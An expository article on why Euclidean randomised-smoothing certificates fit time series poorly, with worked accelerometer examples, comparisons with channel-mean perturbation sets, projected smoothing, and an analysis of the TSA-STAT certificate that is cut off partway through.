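# Why Euclidean randomised-smoothing certificates do not fit time series and feature-based perturbations, and what has been proposed instead

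## What a randomised-smoothing certificate guarantees

Randomised smoothing makes the answers of a classifier provably stable. A classifier is a trained model that sorts inputs into classes, such as motion recordings into activities. The method adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the model on each copy and returns the most frequent answer. A theorem then gives a distance within which no change to the input can alter that answer. In the standard version this distance is Euclidean, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number in the input.

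Researchers developed randomised smoothing on images and later applied it to time series, which are sequences of measurements such as motion-sensor readings. Euclidean distance is often a poor measure of similarity between time series. If a phone sits at a slightly different angle in a pocket, or a walker takes each step a tenth of a second late, the new recording can be far from the original in Euclidean distance even though it shows the same activity. Several groups have therefore proposed certificates that cover regions of other shapes. To judge these, readers need to know exactly what the original certificate covers.

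### Attacks, tests and proofs

An adversarial perturbation is a very small, deliberate change to an input that makes a classifier fail, even one with high accuracy on ordinary inputs. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes the usual case, in which an attacker takes an image that a neural network classifies correctly and computes a change that is too small for a person to notice but makes the network return a wrong class. Time series classifiers have the same weakness. *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists several successful attacks, including some that use smooth perturbations to make the tampering harder to detect.

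An easy way to support a defence is to attack one's own model and report that the attack failed, but a stronger attack may still succeed. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) reports that stronger attacks later broke most published defences that rested on tests alone. Adversarial training, which Dong and colleagues consider the most practical defence of this type, searches for damaging perturbations during training and teaches the model to resist them. A certified defence comes with a proof that covers every permitted alteration, including those that nobody has tried.

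The perturbation set of an input contains all its permitted alterations, meaning the altered versions that should leave the correct answer unchanged. A certificate is a proof that the prediction at one input is the same everywhere in a stated perturbation set. The certified radius is the size of the largest perturbation that the certificate covers, measured in a stated distance. For images, the common choice of set is the Euclidean ball, which contains all points within distance r of the input. Choosing the set requires a judgement that mathematics cannot supply, such as whether two recordings both show a person walking.

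Most certificates, including those from smoothing, are sound but not complete. A certified input has a constant prediction over the set, but an input that fails certification may have one too. Exact methods, which always determine whether the prediction is constant, existed in 2019, but Cohen and colleagues found none that scaled beyond networks of roughly 100,000 activations.

In use, the defender certifies the input they receive, which an attacker may have altered. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) explains why this works for a Euclidean ball. If the attacker moved the input by at most r, the clean original lies within r of the altered input, so a certificate of radius r at the altered input also covers the original. This argument requires a symmetric distance. If an attacker deletes parts of a sequence, the defender has to certify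 against insertions, since those lead from the altered input back to the original.

### A ten-second window

Activity recognition from a phone's accelerometer is a convenient test case because the data are simple and public. In *Activity Recognition using Cell Phone Accelerometers*, Kwapisz, Weiss and Moore (2010) asked 29 volunteers to carry a phone in a front trouser pocket while they walked, jogged, climbed and descended stairs, sat and stood. The phone recorded acceleration along three axes 20 times a second. The researchers cut the recordings into ten-second segments, long enough to hold several repetitions of a step. Each segment is a window of 3 channels and 200 time steps, or 600 numbers.

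Two other sources confirm the sampling rate. The Wireless Sensor Data Mining (WISDM) Lab, which distributes the data, also equates 200 records with ten seconds, and *MONSTER* (2025), a benchmark collection that includes the recordings, lists them at 20 Hz. The window length is only a convention, and *Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation of Time Series* (2022) cuts WISDM data into windows of 128 steps.

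These readings include gravity, which adds about 9.8 m/s² along whatever direction points to the Earth's centre, so the three channels reflect the phone's tilt as well as the leg's movement. Sitting and standing produce no rhythm, and Kwapisz and colleagues found that the two differ mainly in the relative sizes of the three channels. Their classifiers used 43 summary statistics, including each channel's average and standard deviation, rather than the 600 raw numbers.

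### The theorem

Randomised smoothing uses any trained model as the base classifier, together with a chosen noise level σ. At an input x, the smoothed classifier returns the class that the base classifier returns most often on x + ε, where ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, drawn independently for each number in the input. One noisy copy of the accelerometer window requires 600 independent draws.

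Write pA for the probability that the base classifier returns the most frequent class, A, on a noisy copy, and pB for the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed classifier returns A at every x + δ whose perturbation δ has Euclidean norm below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.326, because a standard normal variable falls below 2.326 with probability 0.99. All classes other than A together have probability 1 − pA, so the runner-up cannot have more than that. Putting 1 − pA in place of pB, and using Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p), shortens the formula to

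R = σ · Φ⁻¹(pA),

which is positive whenever pA exceeds one half. Yang and colleagues remark that implementations usually take this form even where the paper states the longer one.

With σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.326 = 1.163. It grows slowly as pA rises, from 0.641 at pA = 0.9 to 1.545 at pA = 0.999.

The theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier, which may be a neural network of any size and design, or a program that computes summary statistics and feeds them to a decision tree. This generality is the method's main attraction, and it is why the proof must cover the worst base classifier that could have produced the observed pA.

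### Why the worst case is a half-space

The noisy copies of x form a Gaussian cloud centred on x. For a fixed perturbation δ, the noisy copies of x + δ form the same cloud shifted by δ. The base classifier returns A on a share pA of the original cloud, and the certificate depends on how small A's share of the shifted cloud could be.

The probability of A in the moved cloud is smallest when the base classifier gives its non-A answers at points that are common in the moved cloud and rare in the original. The ratio of the two Gaussian densities depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ, and it rises steadily in that direction. The worst-case classifier therefore returns A on a half-space whose flat boundary is perpendicular to δ, and another class on the far side. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma of hypothesis testing, applied to two Gaussians.

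The remaining calculation is one-dimensional. For A's share of the original cloud to be pA, the boundary must be σ · Φ⁻¹(pA) from x. Moving the centre a distance ‖δ‖ towards the boundary reduces A's share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ). In the worked case, the boundary is 1.163 away. A's share is about 91% after a move of 0.5 and exactly half after a move of 1.163, where the guarantee ends. For any other base classifier with the same pA, A's share after the same move is at least as large.

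Nobody can improve the radius R without further information, because the base classifier could be the half-space itself. Cohen and colleagues state in a second theorem that, for every perturbation longer than R, there is a base classifier with the same class probabilities whose smoothed prediction changes under that perturbation. If only these probabilities are known, the set that Gaussian smoothing certifies is therefore exactly a Euclidean ball.

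Yang and colleagues give a condition under which smoothing certifies an arbitrary set of additive perturbations. For Gaussian noise of equal strength in every reading, this condition depends only on each perturbation's Euclidean length. This implies, although they do not state it, that a perturbation set of any shape meets the condition only if its longest member is shorter than R. This is a problem for time series, where an engineer may want to allow large changes in one direction and almost none in the others. The Gaussian certificate would then have to cover equally large changes in all 600 directions. Other noise distributions give certified regions of other shapes, but some norms are provably much harder to certify in high dimension.

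### Estimating pA by sampling

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues' CERTIFY procedure estimates it. It runs the base classifier on a small batch of noisy copies, 100 in their experiments, and takes the most frequent class as the candidate A. It then draws a new, much larger batch of 100,000 copies and counts how often the classifier returns A. Reusing the first batch would tend to overestimate pA, because A was chosen for its high count there.

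CERTIFY uses the count to compute a lower confidence bound on pA. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal, 2023) identifies this as the Clopper–Pearson bound for a binomial proportion. If the bound is above one half, CERTIFY substitutes it for pA in the short formula. Otherwise it abstains. With the error level α set to 0.001, the chance that CERTIFY returns a radius that is too large is at most one in a thousand.

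The number of copies limits the radius even when the classifier assigns every copy to A. With n copies all assigned to A, the lower bound on pA is α^(1/n). At σ = 0.5, 100 such copies give a bound of 0.933 and a radius of 0.75. Reaching a bound of 0.99 and a radius of 1.163 takes 688 such copies, and with 100,000 copies the radius cannot exceed about 1.91. These figures are calculated from the published formula. The 0.99 in the worked example is a lower bound on pA, so the observed share of A has to be higher.

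Certification takes a lot of computation. In 2019 it took 15 seconds for a small image from CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for a much larger one from ImageNet. Prediction without a radius needs far fewer noisy copies of the input, and running 100 copies took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet. Zargarbashi and colleagues replace the sampling in the certification step with a single run of the model, but their guarantee is weaker. It limits the rate of false approvals on average over future inputs and no longer holds for each input separately.

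*LipNeXt* (2026), which develops deterministic certificates, objects that an error rate of even 0.1% rules out smoothing where security is critical. This objection has some force against an attacker with unlimited attempts, but it is weaker for a single input. The 0.1% limit holds at every input and the noise is fresh each time, so the attacker cannot find a window where false certificates are more likely than that.

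### One classifier, one ball

The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier. The base classifier may well change its answer inside the certified ball, so an operator who deploys it instead, perhaps to save time, has no guarantee. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026) lists this as a basic limitation in settings such as physics simulation, where users need the original model's outputs.

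Smoothing also lowers accuracy, because the base classifier has to classify noisy inputs. Cohen and colleagues trained their models on inputs with the same level of noise, but ordinary accuracy on ImageNet still fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 44% at σ = 1. The smoothed classifier was correct with a certified radius of at least 0.5 on 49% of test images, and with a radius of at least 3 on 12%.

Even a small change to the procedure can invalidate the proof. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, study systems that discard some noisy copies before the count, such as those on which the base classifier has low confidence. If a system discards nine copies in ten and one class wins 90% of the rest, that class has only 9% of all the noisy copies, and the theorem applies to the 9%. In their simplest counterexample, the input is the number −0.1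 and the formula gives a radius of 0.19 when applied to the remaining copies, but the filtered classifier changes its answer at zero, a distance of 0.1. Counting the discarded copies in the total restores a valid certificate. The ordinary formula also remains valid if the retained inputs form a fixed convex set. By that result, an engineer could discard noisy windows with readings outside the accelerometer's physical range, since the windows within range form a box, which is convex.

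The certificate also covers only one ball around one input, so the next ten seconds of walking need their own certificate. A certified prediction is stable within its ball but can still be wrong. For example, a smoothed classifier can label a walker as jogging throughout the ball. The experiments therefore count only predictions that are both certified and correct.

### Why the ball is tolerable for images

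For photographs, Euclidean distance is an adequate measure of visual similarity when the radius is small. Cohen and colleagues note that, with pixel values between 0 and 1, a perturbation of norm 1.0 can change one pixel by the full range of 255 grey levels, a hundred pixels by 25 levels each, or a thousand by 8. None of these changes turns a photograph of a dog into a photograph of something else, so the certificate covers only changes under which the prediction clearly should stay the same.

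The ball leaves out some changes that nobody would notice. An ImageNet photograph at the usual 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. Brightening them all by one level out of 255 is imperceptible, but it produces a perturbation of norm √150,528 / 255 ≈ 1.52, which a certificate of radius 1.0 does not cover. For images, people have mostly accepted this because the attacks they worry about are small changes tuned to individual pixels, which the ball does contain.

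The omission is harder to accept for the accelerometer window. With readings in m/s², a radius of 1.163 allows a change of 1.163 in one reading, or of 0.047 in each of the 600. A constant offset on one channel can be at most 0.082 m/s². Tilting the phone by about half a degree is enough for gravity to produce an offset of that size on a sensor axis that starts out horizontal.

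## Channel means: two sets that do not contain each other

An offset from tilt moves a channel's mean by the offset's full size. An engineer worried about tilt could therefore define the perturbation set as every alteration that moves no channel mean by more than some amount c. Belkhouja and Doppa (2022), in *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features*, define adversarial examples similarly, by bounding the change in each of several summary statistics. Their TSA-STAT method includes a certificate stated in terms of such statistics.

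The mean set is the set of perturbations with bounded changes to the channel means. The comparison below between this set and the Euclidean ball, and the worked figures, are original to this reference.

### The ball lies inside the mean set

Let δ be a perturbation and b the amount by which it moves the mean of one channel, which is the sum of that channel's T changes divided by T. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a sum of T numbers is at most √T times their Euclidean norm. Hence

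|b| ≤ √T · ‖δ‖ / T = ‖δ‖ / √T.

A perturbation of Euclidean size R can move a channel mean by at most R/√T, so the ball of radius R lies inside the mean set with c = R/√T. With R = 1.163 and T = 200, c is 0.082 m/s², the same as the earlier limit for an offset on one channel. If all three channels shift by the same amount, the limit falls to 1.163/√600 = 0.0475 m/s².

The mean set does not fit inside any ball. Adding a signal that sums to zero over the window does not change the mean, however large the signal is. For example, adding 1 m/s² to every odd-numbered reading of one channel and subtracting 1 m/s² from every even-numbered one leaves the mean unchanged, but this perturbation has norm √200 ≈ 14.1, about twelve times the certified radius. Doubling the amplitude doubles the norm, and the definition of the mean set does not limit the amplitude.

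In each channel, the perturbation δ is a constant offset b plus a zero-mean remainder w. The two parts are orthogonal, so the channel contributes T·b² + ‖w‖² to the squared norm. The ball limits the total of these contributions, whereas the mean set limits only b and leaves w unbounded. If c is below R/√T, the ball also includes offsets that the mean set forbids, so neither set contains the other.

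### What a certificate over the mean set would require

Replacing each channel of a walking window with a flat line at its mean produces a window that looks like the recording of a motionless phone. The replacement changes no mean, so the flat window belongs to the walking window's mean set even when c is zero. Shifting the channels of a jogging window to the same three means puts that window in the set too.

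If a classifier's prediction at a window is constant over the whole mean set, every window with the same channel means gets the same prediction. A classifier with such a certificate at every input would depend only on the three channel means, and not on the remaining 597 of the window's 600 dimensions.

High confidence under noise does not guarantee that two windows with the same mean get the same prediction. Suppose the base classifier returns "moving" when the standard deviation of a channel exceeds 1 m/s² and "still" otherwise. Under noise with σ = 0.5, it returns "moving" on practically every noisy copy of a walking window whose readings vary by 3 m/s², and "still" on practically every noisy copy of the flat window. The two windows have identical means and the probability pA is close to 1 for both, but their predictions differ. So no formula that uses only class probabilities under such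 noise can certify predictions over the mean set for an arbitrary base classifier.

### Standardised series all share one set

Many researchers z-normalise each series before classifying it, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation so that every series has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Any two normalised series then differ by a zero-mean signal, so the mean set around one contains all the others, from every class. A classifier certified over that set gives the same answer for the entire data set.

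Adding more statistics narrows the set less than their number suggests. Belkhouja and Doppa's experiments constrain the mean, the standard deviation, the root mean square and either skewness (a measure of asymmetry) or kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are). The mean and standard deviation determine the root mean square, whose square is the sum of their squares. On standardised series, the first three statistics are therefore 0, 1 and 1 for every example, and only the fourth can distinguish one series from another. None of the five statistics depends on the order of the readings, so a window also stays in the set however its readings are reordered.

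This matters for the UCR archive, the field's standard benchmark collection of 128 data sets. Dau, Bagnall and colleagues (2018), in *The UCR Time Series Archive*, defend standardisation using the example of a data set that tracks an actor's hand on video. If the camera zooms in, or the actor wears high heels to the next session, the raw heights change but the standardised shape does not. They supply raw values for the newer data sets where possible. *On the Use of Relative Validity Indices for Comparing Clustering Approaches* (2024) describes the first 85 data sets as standardised and some of the 43 newer ones as raw. The experiments in *Time Series Classification through Diffeomorphic Time Warping (DiffTW)* (2026) used 85 of the 128, of which 70 were already standardised and nine had to be standardised by hand.

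The older data sets may not all be correctly standardised. Henderson, Bryant and Fulcher (2023), in *Never a Dull Moment*, gave a simple linear classifier only the mean and standard deviation of each series, and it beat chance on 69 of the 128 problems, which would be impossible on correctly standardised data. Only 43 of the data sets are newer, so at least 26 of the 69 must be older ones. Either their standardisation was faulty or the test for beating chance was too generous. *Statistical comparisons of time-series feature sets on classification tasks* (2026) reports a clear fault in ECG200, a set of heartbeat recordings, where the sum of squares of each series separates the classes perfectly, though correct standardisation would make that sum equal for all series.

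### A ball can reach into another class

A Euclidean ball leaves out harmless offsets, and it may also include series from other classes. Belkhouja and Doppa found series of different classes within Euclidean distance 0.3 of each other in Chlorine Concentration, a UCR data set with three classes and 166 readings per series. If the series are standardised, each has norm √166 ≈ 12.9, and two series 0.3 apart have a correlation of about 0.9997.

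They compare this distance with the perturbations of the Fast Gradient Sign method, an attack that shifts readings in whichever direction most increases the model's error. At a setting of 0.3, its average perturbation was "around 0.3". They do not state the norm for that average, but the conclusion holds either way. If 0.3 is the Euclidean size, the attack can move a series as far as a neighbour of another class. If 0.3 is the change in each reading, the Euclidean size is 0.3 × √166 ≈ 3.9, thirteen times the distance.

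Such a pair limits the radii that smoothing can certify. Two certified balls with different predictions cannot overlap, so if the smoothed classifier is right about both series, the two certified radii add up to at most 0.3, and at least one is no more than 0.15. At σ = 0.5, the noisy copies of the two series overlap so much that no rule can identify which series a copy came from more than 62% of the time. Less noise makes them easier to distinguish, but the limit of 0.15 remains. If a correct prediction at either series had a certified radius of 1.163, the classifier would be wrong about the other.

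Belkhouja and Doppa do not report how many such pairs exist, and a few mislabelled series could produce them. Separate evidence suggests that the problem is widespread in this data set. Dau and colleagues report a 35% error on Chlorine Concentration for a classifier that gives each test series the class of its nearest training series in Euclidean distance. This means that for about one test series in three, a ball expanding around the test series reaches a training series of the wrong class first.

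The second measurement uses the l-infinity norm, the largest change to any single reading. HAPT is a collection of activity recordings in 12 classes, each recording having six channels and 200 time steps. On HAPT, the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a successful perturbation by optimisation, produced several changes of l-infinity size 1.5 or more. Many HAPT series with different labels are closer together than 1.5. Belkhouja and Doppa report similar findings for most of their other data sets but give no figures.

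By contrast, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that classes in all four image collections they studied are further apart than twice the usual attack size, except for a handful of duplicates and very noisy images. The smallest l-infinity distance between training images of different classes is 0.212 for CIFAR-10, where the usual attack size is 0.031, and 0.737 for the handwritten digits of MNIST, where it is 0.1. The researchers also prove that whenever classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and robust to perturbations of size r. In Chlorine Concentration, 2r is at most 0.3, so the same reasoning again gives a limit of 0.15.

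Even if a distance separates the classes, it may be a poor guide to which class a sample belongs to. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that a sample can be far from every other class and still be closer to one of them than to its own. The theorem guarantees that a suitable classifier exists, but training may not find it.

### Models that ignore real differences

If the ball crosses a class boundary, training a model to give the same answer throughout the ball teaches it to ignore a difference between classes. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call the resulting errors invariance adversarial examples, in which the true class changes but the model's answer stays the same.

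Suppose the smallest change that alters an input's true class has size ε*, and some harmless change is larger than ε*. A model that is robust only up to ε* may fail on the harmless change, while a model that is robust beyond ε* gives the wrong answer after the class-changing one. Adjusting the radius cannot prevent both errors, because the distance ranks the two changes in the wrong order. Tramèr and colleagues also prove that constructing a distance without such conflicts is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly, since a nearest-neighbour rule using that distance would make no mistakes. Their lemma applies to any distance, so replacing the Euclidean norm with one designed for time series may reduce the conflict but is unlikely to remove it.

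They tested the argument on MNIST, with changes of up to 0.4 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. An automated procedure altered 100 digits, each guided by the training digit of another class that came closest after small rotations and shifts. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand, and 40 people labelled the results. They then tested another group's certified model, which had a proven accuracy of at least 87% at this perturbation size. The model kept the original label on 96% of the automated examples, but its output matched the human labels on only 63% of them (the paper's introduction gives 60%) and on 12% of the hand-edited digits. The certificate was mathematically correct, but its perturbation set contained images that people read as different digits.

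A limit of 0.4 per pixel is very large, and it is too large by Yang and colleagues' measure because it exceeds 0.37, half of MNIST's smallest separation. In the Euclidean example from the same work by Tramèr and colleagues, turning a photograph of a goldfinch into a pineapple took a perturbation of norm 19. The ImageNet radii that Cohen and colleagues reported go up to about 3, so the example is reassuring for photographs, but Chlorine Concentration has no such margin.

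Later work mostly confirms the effect but shows that its consequences can be reduced. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, trained a network against norm-bounded attacks on MNIST, and its accuracy on Tramèr and colleagues' hand-made examples fell from 80.0% to 57.9%. Training on both kinds of example at once raised that figure to 71.0%, but accuracy on the norm-bounded attacks dropped from 88.9% to 79.0%. Rauter and colleagues found the labels from the automated procedure unreliable, so they had ten volunteers label 500 images. Tramèr and colleagues had already tried a simpler remedy, training on rotated and shifted digits, which brought the models closer to human judgement but left those trained against large perturbations worse than an undefended model.

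Two other studies suggest how the invariance arises. According to *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021), an adversarial perturbation shifts the true label probabilities while the training set keeps the original label, which introduces label errors. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) reports that slightly moving very few training samples can make a network ignore a feature it previously used. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) addresses this by separating perturbations that preserve the true label from those that change it.

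Belkhouja and Doppa found that training on time series altered by three norm-bounded attacks lowered accuracy on unaltered test data. They attribute the drop to altered series that no longer belong to their labelled class. This explanation fits the distances they measured, but they do not report relabelling the altered series to confirm it.

### Restricting the set to offsets

If tilt is the concern, the engineer can certify offsets alone. Smoothing then draws one random number per channel and adds it to all 200 of that channel's readings. The noise has three dimensions instead of 600, and Cohen and colleagues' theorem applies to those three. With σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.99, the certificate covers every combination of offsets whose Euclidean norm is below 1.163. One channel can shift by up to 1.163 m/s², or all three together by 1.163/√3 = 0.671 m/s² each. Both figures are √200, or about 14, times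 what the ordinary certificate allows. For a motionless phone, the tolerated tilt grows from about half a degree to almost seven degrees.

The comparison holds pA fixed, which may be unrealistic. Offset noise disturbs the relative sizes of the three channels, which are the main clue for telling sitting from standing. A classifier could perform well under independent noise but poorly under offset noise, so pA must be re-estimated under offset noise.

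However, the certificate covers nothing outside the chosen family of transformations. Changing a single reading even slightly gives a window that no combination of offsets can produce. Tilt belongs to the family only while the phone is still, because rotating a moving phone mixes its channels and changes them by different amounts at different moments. Covering gain changes, drift and timing errors requires larger families.

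### Adding a second constraint

Another option is to keep the bound on the means and also limit the zero-mean remainder. Belkhouja and Doppa show this intersection of a statistical set with a norm ball in a conceptual diagram and describe it as the region of valid additive perturbations. If the engineer allows an offset of up to 0.5 m/s² in each channel and a remainder of norm up to 0.5 over the whole window, the largest perturbation has norm √(600 × 0.25 + 0.25) ≈ 12.3. To cover it, ordinary smoothing at pA = 0.99 would need a noise level of 5.3 m/s² on every reading, more than half of gravitational acceleration.

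Noise that matches the shape of the set does far better. Add independent noise of level σ to every reading and constant noise of level τ to every channel. Dividing each direction by the standard deviation of its noise turns this into the standard case, and the theorem then covers every perturbation with

Σ b² / (τ² + σ²/T) + ‖w‖² / σ² < Φ⁻¹(pA)²,

where the sum runs over the channels and w is now the remainder in all three together. With σ and τ both at 0.5, the engineer's set needs a left-hand side of 3.99, and pA = 0.99 allows 5.41. Any pA above about 97.7% is enough.

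The base classifier has to withstand both kinds of noise at once, which may lower its accuracy. Someone also has to choose the second bound, which has the same weaknesses as the Euclidean ball. A remainder of norm 0.5 is too small to account for a step that comes a tenth of a second late, but in data like Chlorine Concentration it is already large enough to turn a series into one from another class.

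### Letting the model see only the features

A classifier that receives only the means can be certified over the entire mean set. Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023) prove a general version in *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*. They project the input linearly onto a few directions, add noise there and classify the result. If the prediction is constant within radius R of the projected input, it is constant for every perturbation of the original input whose projection has norm at most R. These perturbations form a cylinder that is bounded only along the chosen directions.

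Channel means are such a projection, apart from a scale factor. With noise of level 0.5 on the three means and pA = 0.99, the certificate covers every altered window whose means shift by a combined norm of less than 1.163, however much the rest of the window changes. The earlier impossibility does not apply, because this base classifier can use only the means. It might separate sitting from standing, but it could not distinguish walking from jogging if their average readings were the same.

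On CIFAR-10 images, Pfrommer and colleagues kept 450 of 3,072 dimensions, chosen to retain most of the variation in the data, and lost little accuracy (85.8% against 87.8% for ordinary smoothing). They warn that keeping too few dimensions can make images unclassifiable. They compare certificates by the volume of the certified region within the range of possible inputs, and their method does better on this measure by hundreds of orders of magnitude. However, volume is a doubtful measure of usefulness, because a classifier that uses only channel means would also score very well on it.

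The accuracy that a features-only model loses on time series depends on the features. Henderson and colleagues started with the mean and standard deviation and added 22 features, most of which describe how a series changes over time. This raised accuracy by an average of 33.7 percentage points over 124 problems, though the difference was not statistically significant on 45 of them. In one brain-imaging task, the mean and standard deviation alone identified people with schizophrenia with a balanced accuracy of 67.5%, compared with 63.6% for the full set. In *Highly comparative feature-based time-series classification*, Fulcher and Jones (2014) selected from thousands of features, and their classifiers did better on many data sets than nearest-neighbour classifiers that compare whole series.

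Most of these richer features are not linear projections, so the certified region is no longer a simple cylinder. Smoothing the features still yields a valid certificate, but its radius is in feature units. To interpret that radius for a phone in a pocket, an engineer has to work out how far a given tilt or delay moves each feature. A small disturbance of a nearly flat window can greatly change a statistic such as skewness, which divides by the cube of the standard deviation.

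## TSA-STAT: a certificate stated over statistical features

In TSA-STAT (Time-Series Attacks via STATistical Features), Belkhouja and Doppa offer a bound on how far a channel's mean or standard deviation can move before a classifier that sees the whole recording changes its answer. TSA-STAT is mainly an attack, and its certificate rests on a separate argument. The attack supports the idea of measuring similarity through features, but the proof of the certificate contains several errors, and correcting them leaves a much narrower guarantee.

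### How the attack works

Let S_i(X) be the list of values that one statistic, such as the standard deviation, takes on the channels of a window X. Belkhouja and Doppa call an altered window X′ adversarial if the classifier's answer changes while

‖S_i(X′) − S_i(X)‖∞ ≤ ε_i

for every statistic i in a chosen set. The l-infinity norm picks out the channel with the largest change, so no channel's value may move by more than ε_i. They also tried the Euclidean norm here and found no difference in how well the attack worked.

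The attack builds X′ as a polynomial in the original readings, a₀ + a₁X + a₂X² + …, with each reading raised to the power separately. Each coefficient is an array the same size as the window, so a degree-2 polynomial has 1,800 adjustable numbers for a WISDM window of 600 readings.

Belkhouja and Doppa's theorem that polynomials reach strictly more adversarial examples than additive perturbations makes sense only for universal attacks, in which one set of coefficients has to work on many windows. It cannot be right for a single window, since any X′ equals X plus the difference X′ − X. Their proof treats the additive perturbation as a constant that may not depend on X. The narrower version agrees with their WISDM experiments, in which universal attacks of degree 1 or more fooled the models more often than a constant perturbation did, with little further gain from degree 3 upwards.

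Gradient descent chooses the coefficients by minimising the sum of a classification loss and a statistical loss. The classification loss is the highest score among the other classes minus the score of the attacker's target class. The statistical loss is the sum of the l-infinity changes in all the statistics. The classification loss stops falling once the target class leads by 20, and after that only a lower statistical loss can reduce the total.

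This kind of penalty discourages changes in the statistics but does not enforce the limits ε_i. Belkhouja and Doppa use it because there is no simple way to project a series onto the set with given statistics, and they report that the limits held in a convergence test on WISDM data. However, they accept examples when the total loss is below 0.1, and the classification loss can go down to −20, so that threshold alone does not keep the changes in the statistics small.

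Belkhouja and Doppa began with nine candidate statistics and removed those for which the optimisation converged poorly. They did not test which statistics best preserve the true class. The removed statistics included autocorrelation, which compares a series with a delayed copy of itself and was the only candidate that depends on the order of the readings.

### What the attack achieved

The experiments cover nine data sets with between 3 and 20 classes, including WISDM, HAPT and Chlorine Concentration. Belkhouja and Doppa attacked convolutional networks and measured how often the network predicted the class the attacker had chosen. In most cases the rate was at least 70%, but it was lower on Chlorine Concentration and on Synthetic Control, a set of short artificial series.

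They then tried the same altered series on recurrent networks that the attack had never queried. On one of them, an LSTM, the success rate was 89% for the artificial Cylinder-Bell-Funnel series and 50% for WISDM, but only 5.7% for Character Trajectories, a set of pen movements.

TSA-STAT also fooled models trained to resist three norm-bounded attacks. Belkhouja and Doppa argue that this would not happen if norms measured similarity between time series well. The argument is weak because the training used small perturbations (a setting below 0.4), while TSA-STAT does not limit the norm of its perturbations. A model trained against small changes may well fail on large ones even if norms measure similarity well.

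Accuracy on unaltered test data is better evidence that the altered series usually keep their original class. Unlike the norm-bounded training described earlier, training on TSA-STAT examples did not lower this accuracy and sometimes raised it. One network went from 90% to 97% on Synthetic Control, and another from 83% to 96% on Chlorine Concentration. If the altered series had often belonged to another class, training on them with the old label should have lowered accuracy.

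This makes it plausible that TSA-STAT's examples mostly keep their true class, but Belkhouja and Doppa did not have anyone relabel them. They also did not compare accuracy against ordinary data augmentation, such as adding random noise, which could account for part of the gain.

### The certificate of Li and colleagues

The TSA-STAT certificate adapts an earlier one for images. Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, also smooth with Gaussian noise, but they reach a radius by way of the Rényi divergence. For two lists of class probabilities P and Q, this is

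D_α(P‖Q) = ln(Σ pᵢ^α · qᵢ^(1−α)) / (α − 1).

It is zero when the lists are identical and grows as they become easier to tell apart. The order α is a free parameter.

Li and colleagues prove a lemma about lists whose most probable classes differ. If p₁ and p₂ are the two largest probabilities in P, then D_α(Q‖P) is at least

t(α) = −ln(1 − p₁ − p₂ + 2M), where M = [½(p₁^(1−α) + p₂^(1−α))]^(1/(1−α)).

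So if the divergence is below t(α), both lists have the same winner.

The noise limits the divergence. Passing two random inputs through the same function can only reduce the Rényi divergence between them, a fact known as the data processing inequality. The classifier is such a function. The class probabilities at x and x′ therefore diverge no more than the two clouds of noisy copies do, and for Gaussian noise of level σ that divergence is α‖x − x′‖²/(2σ²). Requiring it to stay below t(α), and choosing the best α, gives a certified radius of σK, where

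K² = max over α of 2t(α)/α.

With p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01, K is 1.91, reached at α ≈ 1.4. At σ = 0.5 the radius is 0.954. The later formula of Cohen and colleagues gives 1.163, the largest radius that can be certified from the same probabilities, so it has replaced this one for Gaussian noise. Li and colleagues' method also works with Laplace noise of scale λ, for which it certifies a total absolute change of up to −λ · ln(1 − p₁ + p₂).

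### How TSA-STAT adapts it

Belkhouja and Doppa replace the single noise level with a covariance matrix Σ, which sets the variance of the noise in each channel and the correlations between channels. They also choose an offset μ_P with one value per channel. Their algorithm draws two batches of noisy copies of the window, one with noise of mean μ_P and one with zero-mean noise, and records how often the base classifier returns each class in each batch.

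If the most frequent class differs between the batches, the algorithm declines to certify the window. If every copy in the shifted batch gets the same class, it returns the largest entry of μ_P as the bound. In all other cases it returns

δ = K / √S,

where S is the sum of all the elements of Σ, and K comes from the two largest class frequencies in the shifted batch.

The supporting theorem (Theorem 2 in the paper) starts from the divergence between the two noise distributions, which Belkhouja and Doppa take to be (α/2) · μ_Pᵀ Σ μ_P. Replacing every entry of μ_P by the largest gives an upper limit of (α/2) · ‖μ_P‖∞² · S. If this limit is below t(α), the two batches must have the same winner, and solving for ‖μ_P‖∞ gives the formula for δ. Belkhouja and Doppa conclude that the classifier gives the same answer for every altered window whose channel means all lie within δ of the originals.

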